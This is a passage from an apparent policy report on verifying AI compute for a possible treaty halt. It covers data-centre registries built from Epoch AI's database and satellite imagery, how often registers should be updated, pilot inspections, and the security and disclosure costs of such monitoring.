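The most direct evidence is for a list of large sites, because researchers have already built one without any legal powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Ten months later it had 86. An intelligence agency with access to electricity records could presumably do better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company statements are not enough on their own and that satellite images provide an independent check. But the study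 builds on Epoch AI's database, so it is not a separate test of how well the method works.

The list would go out of date quickly. When the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips delivered during that year make up about 60 per cent of the total, and some of them go to new buildings. Scher and colleagues propose that states update their registers at least every 90 days once the treaty is in force, and that interval is reasonable for a preparatory list too. They also suggest that countries with sizable AI capabilities start sharing the locations of large data centres now, and that governments fund pilot projects that use open sources or satellite data for verification. A trial inspection at one willing company would replace some of the guesses in the schedule above with measurements, such as how many chips two inspectors can check in a day.

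Preparing for a count requires some permanent monitoring, even if no halt ever comes. Companies would have to disclose sales they now keep private, and anyone who stole the combined lists would learn where a country's most valuable computers are. Governments that do not expect to order a halt may decide that the serial numbers or the site list are not worth these drawbacks. The drawbacks are smaller for old invoices, which sellers can keep in their own files until somebody needs them.
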